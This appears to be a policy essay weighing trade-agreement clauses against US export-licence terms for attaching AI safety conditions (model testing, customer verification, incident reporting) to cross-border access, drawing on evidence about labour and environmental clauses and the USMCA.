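Governments have long used trade agreements to pursue aims other than trade. Almost two-thirds of preferential trade agreements in force cover subjects such as the environment, labour standards and human rights, according to World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*. Research on whether the labour and environmental clauses changed anything is the best available guide to what a safety clause might do.

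Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2026), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, examined 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. They measured how many of 79 labour topics each trade agreement covered, and counted an agreement's labour promises as binding only if it had a way to settle disputes about them. Governments that already plan reforms may be more willing to sign such clauses, so the study used instrumental variables to try to separate the clauses' effect from that tendency. Binding clauses improved labour rights in law but had no detectable effect on them in practice. Non-binding clauses had no significant effect on either.

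Other studies suggest that the institutions around a clause matter as much as its legal force. *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements* (Bazillier and Rana, 2025) found that enforceable clauses led countries to ratify more international labour conventions but did not reduce violations, which fell where an agreement set up institutions for cooperation. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso describe a study by Dewan and Ronconi of 25 Latin American countries. It found that countries that signed a trade agreement with the United States employed more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections because their labour agencies had larger budgets.

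The evidence on labour clauses is mixed. Kareem (2024), in *How do labour provisions in trade agreements affect decent work?*, found that clauses in EU agreements reduced overall violations of workers' rights and that those in American agreements didn't. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso report that the EU clauses reduced violations only in law, and that violations in practice rose under both EU and American agreements.

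Timing may matter too. A study by Kim, which the same review describes, found that when the United States made labour rights a condition of eligibility for a trade agreement, countries strengthened protections more before ratification than after it. A government that wants a partner to build a testing office or an incident reporting system should probably ask for it before the agreement takes effect, while the partner still has something to gain.

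Environmental clauses have a better record of changing conduct. Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, used satellite data to measure forest loss and found that such clauses limited deforestation after agreements took effect. A 2021 version of the study put the average reduction at about 23%. One likely reason for the difference is that satellites can detect deforestation more easily than inspectors can detect labour abuse, which employers can hide. The FAO's *The State of Agricultural Commodity Markets 2022* warns that deforestation could move to countries outside the agreements, which would make the worldwide benefit smaller than the local one.

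AI safety has features of both. A regulator can easily see whether a provider submitted a model for testing, but may not be able to see whether the provider hid a stolen copy of the weights. Monitoring should be easier than in labour regulation, because a few testers and inspectors could cover the main frontier developers, while a labour ministry has to watch thousands of workplaces. Leakage could be worse, though, because a user can switch to another country's model in minutes.

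### A specimen condition

To compare the two tools fairly, it helps to give both the same task. A short condition might read as follows.

A government shall not stop a provider from supplying a covered model to customers in the other country if the provider:

1. verifies who each business customer is and who ultimately owns it;
2. before release, lets a public testing body in either country test the model for dangerous abilities, and corrects any serious weakness the testers find;
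3. reports a serious incident to both countries' regulators within 72 hours of learning of it.

The "covered" models would be those on a list that the two regulators update together. A list would be slower than a computing threshold, but it would include dangerous models that took little computation to train. A "serious incident" could mean the theft of weights, a reliable method of bypassing the safeguards against dangerous uses, or a death or serious injury that the model contributed to. EU data protection law uses the same 72-hour limit for reporting personal data breaches.

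A clinic in Toronto would show its company registration and name its owners, much as it does when it opens a bank account. The condition doesn't require identity checks for ordinary consumers, since these would make private use of a chatbot more intrusive. A criminal could therefore avoid the checks by opening a consumer account. This would hardly matter for a model like Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use.

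### The condition as a treaty clause

If the United States and Canada put this text in a side letter to USMCA, it would bind the two governments but not the companies. A provider would have to meet the three requirements only if it wanted guaranteed access to Canada, so the United States would not need a law making testing compulsory. The US government would still have to write the promise into its export regulations or a statute, because American law prevails over USMCA in American courts.

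Negotiation would take time. USMCA took almost three years from the first round of talks to its entry into force, though a short side letter could be much faster. Canada would have to consent to every requirement and could ask for something in return, such as the United States accepting the results of a Canadian test.

Suppose a provider learns at 5 p.m. on a Friday that someone has found a reliable way around a covered model's safeguards. It must tell both regulators by 5 p.m. on Monday. The Canadian regulator gets the report directly and can warn hospitals or power companies while the provider works on a fix. The clinic keeps using the model in the meantime because the United States has promised not to interrupt a provider that meets the conditions.

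That promise would fail if the US government invoked USMCA's security exception. The side letter could at least add duties to any use of the exception. A government that suspended a compliant provider might have to give written reasons, limit the suspension to the dangerous functions where possible, and review it weekly. An arbitration panel could check whether the government had met these duties without reviewing its security judgement. The United States might refuse even this, but it is a smaller concession than letting arbitrators overrule US security decisions.

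If the provider instead hid the flaw and Canada read about it three weeks later, the provider would lose its guarantee, and Canada could restrict the service. The penalty would fall on the company responsible, whereas an ordinary trade dispute might end in tariffs on unrelated goods. USMCA's rapid-response labour mechanism sets a precedent by letting the United States act against a single Mexican factory.

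### The condition as an export-licence term

BIS could write nearly the same three requirements into a rule. American companies would need a licence to supply a covered model to foreigners, with a general exemption for providers that met the requirements. The rule would bind providers directly, and BIS could demand their records, seek fines or refer cases for prosecution. Canada wouldn't need to agree to the rule and might not know about changes until they took effect.

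On the same Friday evening, the provider would have until Monday to report the flaw, and only to BIS unless BIS had chosen to include foreign regulators. BIS could suspend the exemption that night, and the clinic would lose the model with no right to object. Acting that quickly could prevent serious harm if the flaw gave attackers real help, but if the flaw was minor, an official's mistake would hurt patients in Toronto.

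The rule would also have a weaker legal basis than one on chips, because neither Congress nor the courts have settled whether serving a user over a network is an export. Until one of them does, a provider could challenge the rule in court.

An export rule also covers only foreign access, so a developer could in theory skip the tests and sell the model only to Americans, including a criminal who wanted to attack a Canadian hospital. But few developers would give up foreign sales. Companies that sell one model everywhere would test it for everyone, and the export rule would become a domestic safety rule that Congress had never passed. This would be a large change of policy, because the June executive order disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing models.

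### The two compared

| | Treaty clause | Export-licence term |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Governments, and providers that opt in | Providers, directly |
| Speed | Months or years to agree | A letter can take effect the same day; a public rule takes longer |
| Consent | Both governments | The US government alone |
| Verification | Each country checks its own providers, and the other relies on the result | BIS can inspect American providers' records, but needs foreign help to check customers |
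| Legal review | Arbitrators, if a government brings a case; very limited on security | US courts, on narrow grounds; foreign users have little chance |
| Reach over other suppliers | Providers in member countries | Providers and items under American jurisdiction, wherever they are |
| Reversibility | Slow; leaving USMCA takes six months' notice | BIS can tighten or loosen the terms in days |
| Leakage | Users can turn to non-members' models and open weights | The same, and foreign governments may also pay for substitutes |

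Compliance is hard to verify under both trade rules and export controls. A regulator can read a test report, but can't easily confirm that the model later offered to customers is the one that was tested. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking compliance with an AI treaty, from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing such as satellite images, inspections, and devices built into chips. The easier methods can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the provider's safeguards are running inside it.

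Chip-based methods might let one country check that another is meeting safety conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which software approved by an international body screens each question and answer. A secure part of an ordinary processor then signs a statement that the screening took place, and the AI chips run the calculation only with that signature. The report estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. It would be especially useful to Canada, which has no treaty inspectors in American data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that domestic regulators and treaty bodies need quite different things from such hardware, so a device that satisfied BIS might not satisfy a foreign government.

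Weak verification also affects which tool governments choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the shortage of rules and of ways to check compliance already leads to lower safety standards and blunt policies. A worldwide ban on foreign access is a very blunt policy, and Lutnick would have had less reason to impose one if he could have confirmed quickly that Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

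Quick reversal helps users when a restriction turns out to be unnecessary, but hurts them when an official withdraws access they relied on. Treaties, by contrast, can be too slow to reverse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys existing treaties to work out when states could relax an AI agreement. The simplest solution for the specimen clause is probably to give each entry on the list of covered models an expiry date. A model that looked dangerous in 2026 may be no more capable than a free download by 2028, and checking its customers would then be pointless.

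### Objections and replies

The best argument against a treaty clause is that it would fail in the situation people want it for. When officials believe a model threatens national security, they will use the security exception, and the clinic will lose access as it did in June. But most decisions about access aren't emergencies, and a published list of conditions would help with ordinary ones, such as which foreign organisations can get early access to a new model. It would also make an emergency order more embarrassing to extend, because the government would have to explain why a company that had met every condition still couldn't serve an ally.

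People who care mostly about safety worry instead that a condition that begins as a minimum could become a maximum, because trade agreements exist to remove barriers. Meltzer would have governments explain AI rules that are more restrictive than necessary for the level of risk they accept. A hospital regulator that wanted a stricter test than the agreement required might then face a trade complaint. AI companies would benefit from such a duty, and IBM and Google's charitable arm help fund the Brookings programme that published Meltzer's report. He would let each government set its own tolerance for risk, which answers part of the objection. An agreement should also state plainly that its safety conditions are a minimum, because a safety clause without that statement might do more harm than having none.

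Poorer countries may also struggle to meet the conditions. If access depended on having a national AI regulator, Indonesia could afford one, but a very small state might not. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies for governments that ask. The problem is smaller for remote access because the provider does most of the work, and the partner country would mainly need to confirm who owns a company and help investigate misuse.

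Export controls provoke a more political objection. The suspension strengthened European fears that the US government would use a "kill switch" on advanced AI, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. These fears push buyers towards other suppliers, reducing American influence over how people use AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also raises a concern about accountability, because when officials treat AI access as a security matter, fewer people make the decisions, with less of the usual debate, disclosure and oversight.

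Defenders of the controls can reply that some threats don't leave time for a public debate, and that publishing the details of a flaw would help attackers. Those are good reasons for a short emergency order, but not for making every access decision that way.

Neither trade rules nor export controls bind Chinese developers unless China agrees to join. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so American conditions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it. Open models also limit how strict the conditions can be, because a hospital that finds the conditions too burdensome can download an open model and face none.

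### Using both together

American law already combines international agreements with export licences for nuclear power. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States generally has to conclude a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can get a licence to export reactors or reactor fuel there. The agreement sets the safeguards, and the government still checks individual exports.

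A similar arrangement for AI would put the three requirements in an agreement and make BIS's exemption depend on them. The agreement would give the partner advance notice, written reasons and a share of the incident reports. The export regulations would supply the penalties that a treaty can't impose on a company. In the Friday example, both regulators would know about the flaw by Monday. BIS could still switch off the dangerous functions at once, but the clinic in Toronto could keep using the model to summarise patients' histories.

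Starting with a few countries would be better than waiting for a global treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, also suggest starting with a few major players. Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU have testing bodies, and some have developers. If they joined, a customer that an American company had refused for security reasons couldn't simply switch to a French or Canadian company.

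Adding limits on imports from non-members seems unwise for now, because they would cut members off from Chinese open-weight models, their best fallback if the United States suspends access. Members could instead apply the same testing and incident rules to any company that sells a covered model in their markets, including Chinese companies.

The hardest part is giving the United States a reason to promise anything. Malaysia and Indonesia agreed to align with American export controls without getting a guarantee of access in return. But the administration wants foreign governments to buy complete packages of American AI, and after June any careful buyer will ask what happens if the US government withdraws the model. A conditional guarantee would be a good answer, and the United States would give up little by offering one if it already meant to keep supplying the buyer.

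The Jakarta hospital would gain less than the Toronto clinic because Indonesia would still require health data to be processed domestically. If the provider moved the weights to a data centre near Jakarta, the agreement would need stricter security terms, like those in the Qatar deal.

The 2027 USMCA review is the nearest opportunity to try such a clause. Canada has more reason than most countries to want one, but Mexico may be the more realistic first partner while Canada's trade talks with the United States remain suspended.
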